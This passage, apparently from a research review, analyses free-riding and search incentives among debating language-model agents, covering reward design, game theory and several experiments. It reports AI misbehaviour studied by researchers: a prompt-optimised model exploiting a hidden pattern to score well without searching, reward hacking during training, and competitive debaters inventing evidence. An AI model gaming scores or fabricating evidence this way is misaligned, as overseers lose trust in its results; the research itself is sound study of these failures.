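| Own answer minus own costs | 29% | 18% | 46% | 2.40 |
| Summed reward | 53% | 2% | 84% | 2.70 |
| For comparison: one assigned searcher | – | 0% | 0% | 3.04 |

Leaving costs out of the reward is no better here than free-riding. All five copies search, and whoever funds the computation nets B − c per copy, the same as each copy gets in the selfish equilibrium. The summed reward does better than both. Its effect is more striking when B is below c. At B = 0.4, copies trained on their own rewards minus their own costs never search, whereas copies trained on summed rewards each search 20% of the time.

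The derivation assumes small updates, symmetric roles and on-policy training, in which the debates used for each update come from the current version of the model. It also assumes that the method doesn't distort the rewards before using them. Many methods, however, first subtract an average reward. If that average covers only the copies in one debate, the shared benefit cancels out, because a discovery gives every copy B. The only remaining difference is that the copies that searched lose c, so own-reward training would drive searching to zero however large B is. Averaging over eight separate debates on the same question lowers the search probability only from 29% to 27%.

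### Evidence from trained language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) compared the two updates in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by training language models against copies of themselves. In one of their games, two players repeatedly divide coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player sees only part of the information that determines who values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. They do best over time by being honest and letting the coins go to whoever values them more.

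When each player was trained on its own reward, the players learned to claim every coin and earned 27.5 per round. When they were trained on the sum of their rewards, they earned 49.9, almost the maximum. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model that Piche and colleagues tested started with better results than purely greedy play gives, but drifted towards greedy play when trained on its own reward. These results support the argument about gradients, but they are weaker evidence about exploration, because the players had nothing to search for.

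One of Jha and colleagues' tasks comes closer to debate. Each of four copies received a private number, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted a complete, sorted list of all four. Teams trained on the team reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams in which each copy was rewarded only if its own list was right. Under the individual reward, a copy gained nothing by sending its number, which was useful only to the others. During training, copies increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. Jha and colleagues liken this to a public goods game.

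The copies in that task withheld something they already had. In a second task, the copies had to search for the exit of a branching maze, and own rewards worked about as well as the team reward. But only the copy that reached the exit earned the own reward, so a copy couldn't profit by waiting for another to get there. A deliberative debater scored on its final answer can profit by waiting, because it gets full credit for an answer that another debater found. The maze result therefore fits the theory but doesn't test the case that matters most for debate.

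Copies in the maze kept reporting dead ends to rivals who might then beat them to the exit, and the reason for this is less obvious. Their training started with demonstrations in which explorers made such reports, and 200 updates may not have been enough to remove this behavior. Jha and colleagues also trained each condition only once, using models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and caution that further runs could change some findings.

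### Overlapping effort and missing effort

The summed reward removes the conflict of interest between the copies, but they still have no way to decide who should search, so their efforts often overlap.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, explain why further training may not fix this. They studied games in which all players receive the same payoff and players in the same position use the same strategy. If no small change to the common strategy raises the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing alone, even drastically. This is because if one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action, all the players sharing its strategy could shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. Usually at most one player would then act differently, and that change would help on average, so the original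 strategy can't have been a local optimum.

Improving on such a point can therefore require at least two players to change in different ways. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both drive to the same one. If the taxis have to follow the same policy and can't communicate, they do best by each tossing a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Reprogramming one taxi doesn't raise that average, because the other still tosses a coin, but the team earns 2 if both are reprogrammed to always go to different groups.

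Debaters with separate weights could specialise, and in the search game this can happen even when each is trained on its own reward. If one debater searches slightly more than the rest, the others have less reason to search, which gives the first more reason to. Training then tends towards one searcher and four lazy agents, which contribute nothing. The searcher gets 2.40 and the others get 3.20 each, for an average of 3.04, the same as with an assigned searcher. Free-riding does no harm to the group here, but only because a second search is worthless, which it isn't in the two-debater snowdrift game.

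Communication can also help copies divide the work. In Jha and colleagues' maze, every room listed its doors in the same order, and copies that couldn't send messages tended to start with the first one. They did much worse when the exit lay behind the third door. Copies that could send messages claimed different branches and found the exit about equally often wherever it was. Their routes overlapped about half as much, and they found the exit 19 percentage points more often than copies that couldn't send messages.

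When a good result requires two debaters to make an effort at once, training can also lead to neither making any. In the two-debater stag hunt, searching takes 4 points off a debater's score, and each debater gains 8 points if both search. If both search with probability x, each gets 8x² − 4x points on average. The slope of this expression, 16x − 4, is negative when x is below 25%, so summed rewards push a pair that starts there towards never searching. With own rewards, the slope is 8x − 4, which is negative below 50%. Summed rewards therefore halve how often the pair must search at the start to avoid this outcome, but a model that hardly ever searches may still never discover that searching together earns more points.

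### Winning before a judge

A competitive debater has its own incentive to search for new arguments. If a new argument would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the reward for winning is 10, finding that argument raises its expected reward by 2. It can't gain this by waiting for its opponent to search, since anything the opponent finds is likely to count against it. Debaters could still free-ride if several argued the same side, because they would share the win. Giving opponents the sum of their rewards would remove the incentive to search, since one debater's win is the other's loss and the total never changes.

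The same reward gives a debater no reason to care whether its argument is sound. An argument that raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points adds 2 to its expected reward whether it is true or only looks true. The reward also gives a debater no incentive to propose a third answer that is better than either side's, as Alice could by proposing Hawaii under the rules of Irving and colleagues. Competition does reward objections to the opponent's answer, which would be enough in the car-wash debate if one side were already arguing for "drive".

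The harshest formal assessment of competitive debate comes from Chen and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They consider two debaters who hold opposite views on a yes-or-no question. The judge starts with both debaters' initial reasoning and updates correctly, by Bayes' rule, on whatever they say next. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the judge makes just as many errors as without the debate.

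The proof has two parts. First, the judge can always ignore the debate, so it never has to do worse than without one. Second, there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge learns nothing because both debaters argue in exactly the same way whatever the truth is. They can do this because each debater's payoff depends only on the verdict.

Chen and colleagues assume that the judge in consensus-seeking debate receives only the points on which the debaters agree. These points can't contain more information than the whole transcript, so the judge does no better than it would with the whole transcript, and does worse if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have reversed a wrong verdict. A third, collaborative protocol rewards each debater for how much its messages reveal about the right answer. According to Chen and colleagues, the guaranteed error rate is lowest for collaboration,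 then consensus, then competition, with ties possible.

This ranking comes partly from the definitions, because Chen and colleagues evaluate competitive debate by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge and the other two by the one that is best. They acknowledge that competitive debate can have informative equilibria and that other researchers have found it informative in experiments. Their model also leaves out searching, since the debaters start with all the information they will use. It therefore gives reason to think that the judge may not benefit from what competing debaters find, but not that competition makes them search less.

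The babbling result depends on false arguments being as easy to make as true ones. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) assumes instead that the judge can check arguments, so the facts limit what each side can say. In its example, a politician asks two economists, one for a higher minimum wage and one against, to give four historical cases each. There are 32 cases supporting one side and 8 supporting the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. Both economists can easily produce four, so the politician can't work it out from the cases alone.

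Heckett and Conitzer solve this by announcing a random ranking of all possible submissions in advance and picking the side whose submission ranks higher. One economist can choose among 35,960 sets of four cases and the other among only 70. If each submits their highest-ranked set, the economist with less evidence wins about 0.2% of the time. The ranking is unrelated to the quality of the cases, but the method works because the better-supported side has more sets to choose from.

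Such a rule would also reward searching, since every additional case increases a side's chance of having the top-ranked set. This is an inference, because Heckett and Conitzer's debaters know all their arguments from the start. The reward could be excessive, because each side would gain by finding more cases even after it was clear which side the evidence favoured, and much of the effort would only cancel out the opponent's.

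Chen and colleagues also compared the three protocols by having models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. They measured success with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed errors more than false alarms. The table shows averages over ten runs for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
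| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case, while consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other. Competition did a lot of damage, but collaboration beat consensus by only 0.6 to 2.6 points in the four pairings that Chen and colleagues ran ten times.

These differences don't isolate the effect of incentives. The debaters got their goals from prompts, not from training rewards. The collaborative prompts also called for quotations, which a program checked against the source. The collaborative protocol skipped the debate whenever both models gave the same first answer, so it couldn't uncover a shared mistake. Competitive debate improved when Chen and colleagues let it skip those cases too, but it still did worse than collaboration.

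Training may make competition more effective. In the 2024 self-play experiment, training language models to win debates made judges more accurate. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts can learn which arguments survive an opponent's reply, whereas a prompted debater has only the instruction to win. How well this works depends on how often the judge and the opponent catch bad arguments.

### Reaching agreement

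A reward purely for agreement removes free-riding because it makes searching for flaws worthless to every debater. Any answer they all give is an equilibrium, and in the car-wash debate, a model that mentions the missing car risks breaking the agreement on "walk". None of the models is waiting for another to find the flaw, though observers might mistake their silence for free-riding.

Designers can reward agreement alongside other goals. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for how closely its answer resembles a coordinating model's final answer, for its score on the task, and for its contribution to the group's solution. This reward trains small networks that adjust how randomly each model chooses its words and how strongly it avoids repetition, rather than training the language models themselves.

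A simplified example shows how rewarding agreement can discourage debaters from sharing discoveries. Suppose a debater earns 0.6 for matching the final answer and 0.4 for being right, and it knows the others have agreed on a wrong answer. Going along with them earns 0.6. Giving the right answer earns 0.4 for certain, plus 0.6 if the coordinator adopts it, so dissent earns more on average only if the chance of adoption is above one in three. Below that, the debater does better to keep the discovery to itself, and it would have had no reason to look for it.

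### How much control designers have

Developers decide how search effort affects a debater's reward, whereas a committee chair can't change how burdensome members find searching. Developers can leave out any penalty for search effort or apply it to the whole team, so that a debater gains no advantage over its teammates by leaving the search to them. Shared rewards are already used for language models. Besides the two systems above, *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes training in which every contributing agent receives the same score for the final outcome. On this view, free-riding in a jointly trained team is a mistake in the reward that developers can correct.

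That is a good argument for teams that train together on one reward, but developers also have reasons to bring back individual scores. Long answers use a lot of compute, and the easiest way to shorten them is to penalise each agent for the length of its own answers. Shared rewards also become noisier as teams grow, because each agent's score depends on what all the others do. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares a shared reward with an estimate of what each agent contributed. The estimate had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents and 9% as much with nine. A large team may therefore learn faster from individual credit, but if that credit leaves out part of a search's benefit to other agents, the private share again falls below the full benefit.

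Debaters may also meet partners that trained on different rewards. In the coin game, when Piche and colleagues paired models trained on summed rewards with models trained on their own, the cooperative models earned 17.5 per round and the selfish ones 50.6. The search game shows the same pattern in milder form. If four debaters each search 53% of the time, the rate they learned from the summed reward, they leave the question unsearched only 5% of the time. For a fifth debater that maximises its own payoff, searching would add 0.16 on average and subtract 0.8. It therefore never searches and gets 3.04, while the others get 2.62 each.

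Payoffs may influence models without any joint training. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the model Fable made a costly query 64 percentage points more often when its reward depended entirely on the team's result than when it depended entirely on its own. The team still never succeeded, even with the additional queries.

Most debates today are between models that were trained to answer questions alone. A length penalty during that training could teach a model to search too little, but the model would search just as little by itself as in a debate. The penalty couldn't teach it to rely on partners, because it trained without any.

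## What models do when search is costly and others benefit

A model that never trained with partners may still leave work to them if its instructions say that doing the work lowers its own score. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Dane Malenfant tested this with a game in which an agent can give up some of its score to learn a fact that only another agent needs. Other researchers have entered language models in public goods games, told a model that reviewers would check its answer, or trained two agents to solve problems together. These studies bear on the penalty for searching. None of them involves a debate with a penalty for revising, so applying their results to debaters is an inference.

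### A fact that only someone else can use

In the two-agent version of Malenfant's game, each agent has its own case with four options of known value. One option is unsafe, but the agent can't see which. The game goes like this:

1. Each agent either answers a question of its own (the local move) or pays a cost k to learn which of the other agent's options is unsafe (a query).
2. An agent that made a query can post an anonymous warning.
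3. Each agent picks an option from its own case. The right choice is the most valuable safe one.

An agent earns 0.35 for a correct local answer and 0.15 for the right final choice. If both agents make the right final choice, each earns another 0.50. Making a query normally lowers an agent's payoff by 0.10. The table shows the payoffs if agents pass on what they learn, heed any warning they receive, and choose wrongly if they receive none.

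| | B queries | B stays local |
|---|---|---|
| **A queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **A stays local** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. Both agents querying is an equilibrium, because stopping would cut an agent's payoff from 0.55 to 0.50. Both staying local is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that an agent that switches alone ends up worse off. A lone querier gives up 0.35 and loses another 0.10 by querying. Its warning helps its partner, but nobody has investigated its own case, so the team gets no bonus. Malenfant proves that all agents staying local is a strict equilibrium for any number of agents and any division of the bonus. A bigger bonus can't rule it out, because a lone querier never receives the bonus.

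An agent gains by querying only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will query too, because otherwise the expected bonus doesn't exceed the 0.45 it gives up. If the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents have less reason to search in this game than in most deliberative debates. In those debates, a debater that finds a flaw in the accepted answer can also correct its own answer, but an agent in this game learns nothing about its own case from a query.

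### How much of the benefit has to come back

To isolate the effect of the private share, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queries, posts a true warning and follows any warning it gets. The team bonus, worth 1 point to the pair in total, then depends only on whether the tested model queries. If the model receives a share α of that point, querying pays when α is greater than the 0.35 the model gives up plus the cost of the query. The boundary is

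α*(k) = 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10, for example, the model needs a share of at least 0.45. At a share of 0.40 it earns 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by staying local, even though its query would raise the pair's total from 0.40 to 1.10.

Five large models each made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of share and cost. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which they queried. "Just below" and "just above" mean that querying changed the model's own payoff by −0.05 and +0.05, respectively.

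| Model | All cases where querying loses | Just below the boundary | At the boundary | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Malenfant defined a model's actual boundary as the share at which it began to query more than half the time, and compared this with the predicted boundary at nine query costs. The average error was 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every setting, so they have no boundary to compare.

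Opus switched close to the predicted point, but its small error is a little misleading because the model still queried about 59% of the time when querying would have lost it more than 0.05. Only Sol and Nemotron consistently behaved like the theory's self-interested agents.

All five models answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so miscalculation doesn't explain the other models' choices. In the short rationales that Malenfant asked for, Fable typically acknowledged that the local move had the higher payoff but refused to let the other agent make an unsafe choice. Muse sometimes reasoned this way and sometimes based its choice on its own payoff. These rationales match what the models did but may not be the cause.

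Two features of the set-up limit what we can conclude about debaters. The instructions made the private payoff the objective, so Sol may have refused to query at a loss because it was following instructions, not because of its own preference. The hidden option is also labelled "unsafe", which gives a model trained to avoid harm a reason to search regardless of the payoffs. A debater has no such label to prompt it to look for a flaw in an answer about a car wash.

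### When the partner isn't scripted

Fable was no longer generous when nothing guaranteed that its partner would do its part. The table shows results, in percent, for free play between two agents with k = 0.10. Information counts as used if the query led to a warning and the warning led to the right choice.

| Model | Queries | Information used | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
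| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4 | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| Fable 5 | 26.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

One possible reason is caution, since Fable's query was certain to help with a scripted partner but could be wasted in free play. Fable's query rate also fell to 5.6% at k = 0.15, where querying stops being an equilibrium. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because even when queries were free, Fable made them only 56% of the time and the team never succeeded. Fewer than half of its games at k = 0.10 followed the required format, so some of the apparent unwillingness to search may be trouble with the game.

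Sol erred in the other direction. At k = 0.20 a self-interested player should stay local, but Sol queried 78% of the time, and its rate fell below half only when the cost reached 0.35. The pair gains from querying up to a cost of 0.30, so in free play Sol came closer to maximising the pair's payoff than its own. When instructed to maximise its own payoff, Sol never queried at a loss, so a fixed level of selfishness can't explain both results.

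The game extends to larger groups by arranging the agents in a ring, where each can look up a fact for the next one. Opus queried 90% of the time in a group of two, 61% in a group of four and 15% in a group of ten, always in the correct format, and increasingly took the local reward instead. The bonus requires every agent to query, so each agent has to be surer of the others as the group grows. In a group of ten, querying is worthwhile only if each of the other nine queries with a probability of at least 98.8%. Larger groups also search less in the one-shot search game, but there the reason is that each agent can probably rely on somebody else to search.

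Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten, but the team succeeded only 69% of the time. That is about the rate you would expect if ten agents each independently got their part right 96% of the time. A debate that depends on every member's contribution could therefore fail often even if nobody free-rides.

### Public goods games and reasoning

A standard public goods game isolates the conflict over who contributes by leaving out the search. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. When a player puts in 100 points, all four players get 50. The group gains 100, but the contributor loses 50 and so has a reason to keep the points.

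GPT-4o became less cooperative the more it reasoned. When prompted to reason for five or six steps before deciding, it contributed about 60% less often. Further steps didn't restore cooperation, and with fifteen it contributed in only a third of trials. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason also become free-riders in public goods games. Malenfant cites a related experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in which models chose effort levels closer to the equilibrium when they deliberated more.

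Reasoning may make a model better at pursuing the objective that its instructions suggest, without necessarily making it selfish. In a one-shot public goods game, keeping the money always pays more, so a model that works out the payoffs and acts on them will keep it. In Malenfant's game at k = 0.10, the same calculation favours querying if the partner is reliable, and Sol always queried. If this explanation is right, stating individual payoffs in a debate prompt could cause free-riding in capable models that would otherwise have searched. Nobody has shown this in a debate, and a debater could not make this calculation if its prompt mentioned no payoffs.

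### Success without any search

Malenfant also tried to improve the models' play by optimising their prompts with GEPA. This method has a model read its past games and their scores and propose new instructions, and keeps those that raise the score. With Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had found a shortcut. In the standard version of the game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, a pattern that is visible only across many games. Three separate runs of the optimiser all produced the same rule, which is to skip the most valuable option and take the next one. An agent that follows this rule can also collect the local reward, for a total of 1.00, compared with 0.55 for querying.

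To confirm that Muse was relying on the pattern, Malenfant kept the optimised prompts and changed the game. When every option was equally likely to be unsafe, team success fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, it fell to zero, even though choosing the most valuable option would always have been right. With the original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89% of the first set of games and 100% of the second. For Opus, the optimiser produced one prompt that relied on queries and two that relied on the shortcut. All three scored 100% in the original game, but only the first still did after the change.

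An agent using the shortcut doesn't depend on its partner, so this isn't free-riding. But anyone who watched only the team's score would have concluded that cooperation had improved. Debaters optimised on trick questions like the one about the car wash could similarly learn to reject whatever answer seems obvious. They could then score well on those questions without looking for a flaw, but get ordinary questions wrong.

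Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a query for the difference it makes. It works in three steps:

1. Build sets of "twin" games that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. No rule based on what the agents can see is right in all of them.
2. Replay each game with and without the query. The value of the query is the score with it minus the best score without it.
3. Credit the query with its lowest value across the twins, or with nothing if that value is negative or the model didn't query in all of them.

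Suppose the partner queries. If the tested agent also queries, the two average 0.55. If it stays local and its partner then picks the unsafe option, they average 0.20, so the tested agent's query was worth 0.35. In another twin, the partner might have chosen correctly by luck, and the average without that query would be 0.775. The query would then be worth −0.225 and earn no credit. This makes credit hard to get, but CREDIT also selects prompts by their worst score across the twins, which is 0.55 for querying and 0.20 for staying local. CREDIT trains the search, the warning and the use of the warning separately before combining them, so that a failure in one doesn't hide progress in another.

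With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried in 99% of cases in the original game, but the team succeeded in only 42%, because agents often failed to pass on the information or use it.

The method may have made the two large models search too much. When the unsafe option is also the least valuable, a warning is useless, yet both models kept making queries to get one. In that version, none of Opus's queries and only 7% of Muse's led to a better result than a replay without the query. CREDIT also requires someone who knows the hidden facts and can replay the game with different facts. That is easy in an artificial game but much harder in a debate over a question whose answer nobody knows.

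### Being told that others will check

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, asked whether models put in less effort when they think they are part of a group. The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Shehata and Li told a single model that a number of named AI reviewers would evaluate its answer and correct any errors. The reviewers did not exist, and no live debate took place.

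The model had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. If there were two or more reviewers, the model was also told that they all agreed on it. Shehata and Li ran 22,500 trials with three models, placing the task in background text from three sets of test questions. The table shows how often two of the models gave the right code, in percent.

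| Model and source of the background text | No reviewers | One reviewer, no stated view | Two reviewers, both wrong | Five reviewers, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |

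The third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did equally well whatever it read about reviewers. It was always right with two of the background texts and right about half the time with Multi-Challenge.

The most useful comparison for free-riding is between no reviewers and one, because a single reviewer gives the model a reason to expect help but no answer to copy. If models left the work to others whenever they expected a check, accuracy should fall when one reviewer is added. Across all three models, it fell by four points or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 with Multi-Challenge, it dropped from 98% to 25%. The model rarely adopted the wrong code, so it seems to have given up on the task. It may have been leaving the work to the reviewer, but the experiment doesn't establish why this happened with only one model and one kind of text.

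Accuracy dropped much more when the reviewers supposedly agreed on a wrong answer, which looks like conformity. Accuracy was usually lowest with two reviewers and higher again with five, whereas the bystander effect would predict lower accuracy in larger groups. However, the identity and order of the reviewers also varied between conditions.

Some models apparently did the search and then disregarded the results. With SWE-bench text and two reviewers, only 23% of GPT-5.4's answers were right, but its written reasoning scored an average of 3.40 out of 5 for citing the three facts. A model that had skipped the search to save effort would be unlikely to cite so much of the evidence. Shehata and Li treat the score as 68% and subtract the accuracy to get a "gap" of 45 points. Because reasoning that cites no facts still scores 1 out of 5, this gap doesn't measure how often the model found the right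 answer but reported another.

Each member's contribution can also shrink in a group without anyone doing less. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) fitted the same curve to debates between language models and to three experiments with human groups. On this curve, N members achieve N^t times as much as one. For people, t was between 0.49 and 0.90, so eight people achieve roughly three to six times as much as one. For debating models, t was at most 0.13, so eight models achieve at most 1.3 times as much as one.

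That looks like extreme idleness, but the models' answers were also correlated at 0.56 to 0.85, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 for people. Eight debaters who all work hard but make the same mistakes do little better than one. Bertalanič and Fortuna say their comparison concerns the shape of the decline and isn't a claim that models loaf.

### Idleness with nothing to gain

Agents can become idle in training even if idleness earns them nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) studies ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans the solution and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both run on the same weights with different instructions. They share one reward, which depends only on the final answer, so neither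 loses reward by working harder. By the reasoning of the search game, neither has an incentive to free-ride.

Yet training produced a lazy agent. In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent wrote nothing. The meta-thinking agent then ended the discussion, and the reasoning agent reported 2,520 instead of the correct answer, 1,260. The reasoning agent could have caught the mistake if it had counted the letters itself.

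Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of each step in the discussion by blocking the model's attention to everything an agent had written in that step and recording how much this changed the probabilities of the words in the next step. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the meta-thinking agent dominated afterwards. Over a longer run, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero.

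On the 500 problems in MATH500, accuracy fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. That is a difference of three problems, so the scores alone are weak evidence of harm. Comparing the pair with a single model trained by the same general method is more informative. On average over seven tests, the trained pair scored 52.0%, slightly better than an untrained pair (50.2%) but worse than the single model (55.1%).

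Instructions helped a little. When Zhang and colleagues told the reasoning agent never to give empty or trivial responses and told the meta-thinking agent to leave the calculations to its partner, the gap in influence narrowed and accuracy on MATH500 rose to 75.6%. The reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

### Where the idleness came from

ReMA's training method generates several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. It applies the result to every turn in the attempt, regardless of which agent took it. If the two agents succeed, a blank turn gets the same credit as the turn that solved the problem.

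The method also divides the update for each turn by the number of turns, T, so that long discussions don't count for more than short ones. Let Z be the size of a turn's update before this division. For a short and a long attempt that start in the same way and earn the same reward, Zhang and colleagues show that

(update in the short attempt) / (update in the long attempt) = (T_long / T_short) × (Z_short / Z_long).

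If two attempts have equal values of Z but one has two turns and the other has four, each turn in the shorter attempt gets twice the update. During the first twenty steps of training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns than others. Training therefore reinforces attempts with a lazy agent more strongly when both kinds succeed.

The theorem explains less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues add that when a short and a long attempt both fail, training penalises the short one less. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger. That larger penalty can cancel out the larger reward that short attempts get when they succeed. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, whether or not the reasoning agent idles. A success is then worth +0.5 relative to the average and a failure −0.5. Dividing by the number of turns gives ±0.25 per turn for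 a two-turn attempt and ±0.125 for a four-turn one, and both average zero. In this simple case, the division couldn't create an advantage for idle attempts, though it would magnify any they already had.

The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, has three parts. First, it removes the division by the number of turns. Second, it adds a bonus for a step's influence, which it estimates from how the probability of the next step changes when that step is missing. It averages this estimate over steps that express nearly the same idea, so that the wording matters less. Third, it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this if it makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

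Both agents' influence grew with this training. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 78.6%, and the average over the seven tests rose to 58.4%, above the single model's 55.1%. The table shows the results on four of the tests when Zhang and colleagues left out one part at a time.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
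| Still dividing by the number of turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without the influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Every part seems to help, although AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 only 40, so a few lucky answers could account for some of the differences. Some of the gain may also come from something other than reduced idleness. To teach the model to restart, Zhang and colleagues first trained it on worked examples with deliberate errors, and that training alone could improve its mathematics.

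Zhang and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, which was to have a separate model score the quality of every turn, but training collapsed after about thirty steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, meaning the agents learned to get high scores without solving the problems.

### Telling an incentive from a faulty learning signal

A free-riding agent and one that training has accidentally taught to be idle respond to different changes, but they can look the same in a transcript because both write little while their partner does the work.

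An experimenter can test for a private incentive by changing only the agent's share of the benefit, while keeping the total benefit, the partner's behaviour and the learning method the same. A free-rider should start to search once its share covers the cost of searching. Malenfant ran this test, and Sol and Nemotron switched at almost exactly that point. The models did not learn between those decisions, so a fault in the learning method can't explain the switch.

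To test for a faulty learning signal, the experimenter can leave the rewards alone and change how training turns them into updates. In ReMA, giving the reasoning agent a larger share of the reward would make little sense, because it already receives the full reward for a right answer and no penalty for effort. A clean test is to remove the division by the number of turns. If the agent then becomes active, the division was causing its inactivity.

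The influence bonus rewards each agent for its own contribution, so it would also motivate an agent that had been idle out of self-interest. The ablations by Zhang and colleagues therefore don't fully settle the cause. Without the bonus, the version that no longer divides by the number of turns scored higher than ReMA on three of the four tests and the same on the other. The gains were slight except on Gaokao2023en, where the gain was more than five points. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't directly show how active the reasoning agent was.

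Among training experiments, Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task, which compared individual rewards with a team reward, comes closest to the first test. For debate, an experimenter could combine the two manipulations by training some debaters on a shared reward and others on their own reward minus their own search costs, with and without the division by turns in each case. If debaters stopped searching only under the individual reward, the cause would be an incentive. If they also stopped under the shared reward, but only with the division, the cause would be the learning signal.

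## Rewards and debate rules that restore the search

In the one-shot search game, a debater leaves the work to others if its share of a discovery is worth less than the effort of searching, or if another debater will probably make the discovery anyway. A designer can respond by raising the searcher's share, reducing the effort of searching, changing what a debater gains or loses by revising its answer, or removing the chance to wait and watch. Researchers have tried versions of all four, mostly on mathematics problems. They usually measured accuracy rather than how much each model searched, so the claim that a change prevents free-riding is often an inference.

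### Paying for what a search adds

One way to set a searcher's private share is to credit each debater with its marginal contribution, which is the group's score with that debater's input minus the score without it. Suppose the group scores 1 if anyone notices that the car has to be at the car wash, and debaters A and B both look for a flaw in the answer "walk".

| Who finds the flaw | Group's score | A's credit | B's credit |
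|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both debaters find the flaw, neither gets credit, because the group would still have scored 1 if only one of them had found it. Rewarding the second search would encourage waste, even though withholding credit looks unfair. If both debaters then stop searching, the group's score falls to 0, and either of them can earn full credit by starting again.

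In the search game with five debaters, B = 3.2 and c = 0.8, a discovery is worth 16 points to the group. If each of the others searches with probability x, a debater gains 16(1 − x)⁴ − 0.8 on average by searching. The same expression applies to copies trained on their summed reward, so the debaters again end up searching 53% of the time. At that rate, a searcher gains 15.2 points 5% of the time and loses 0.8 otherwise.

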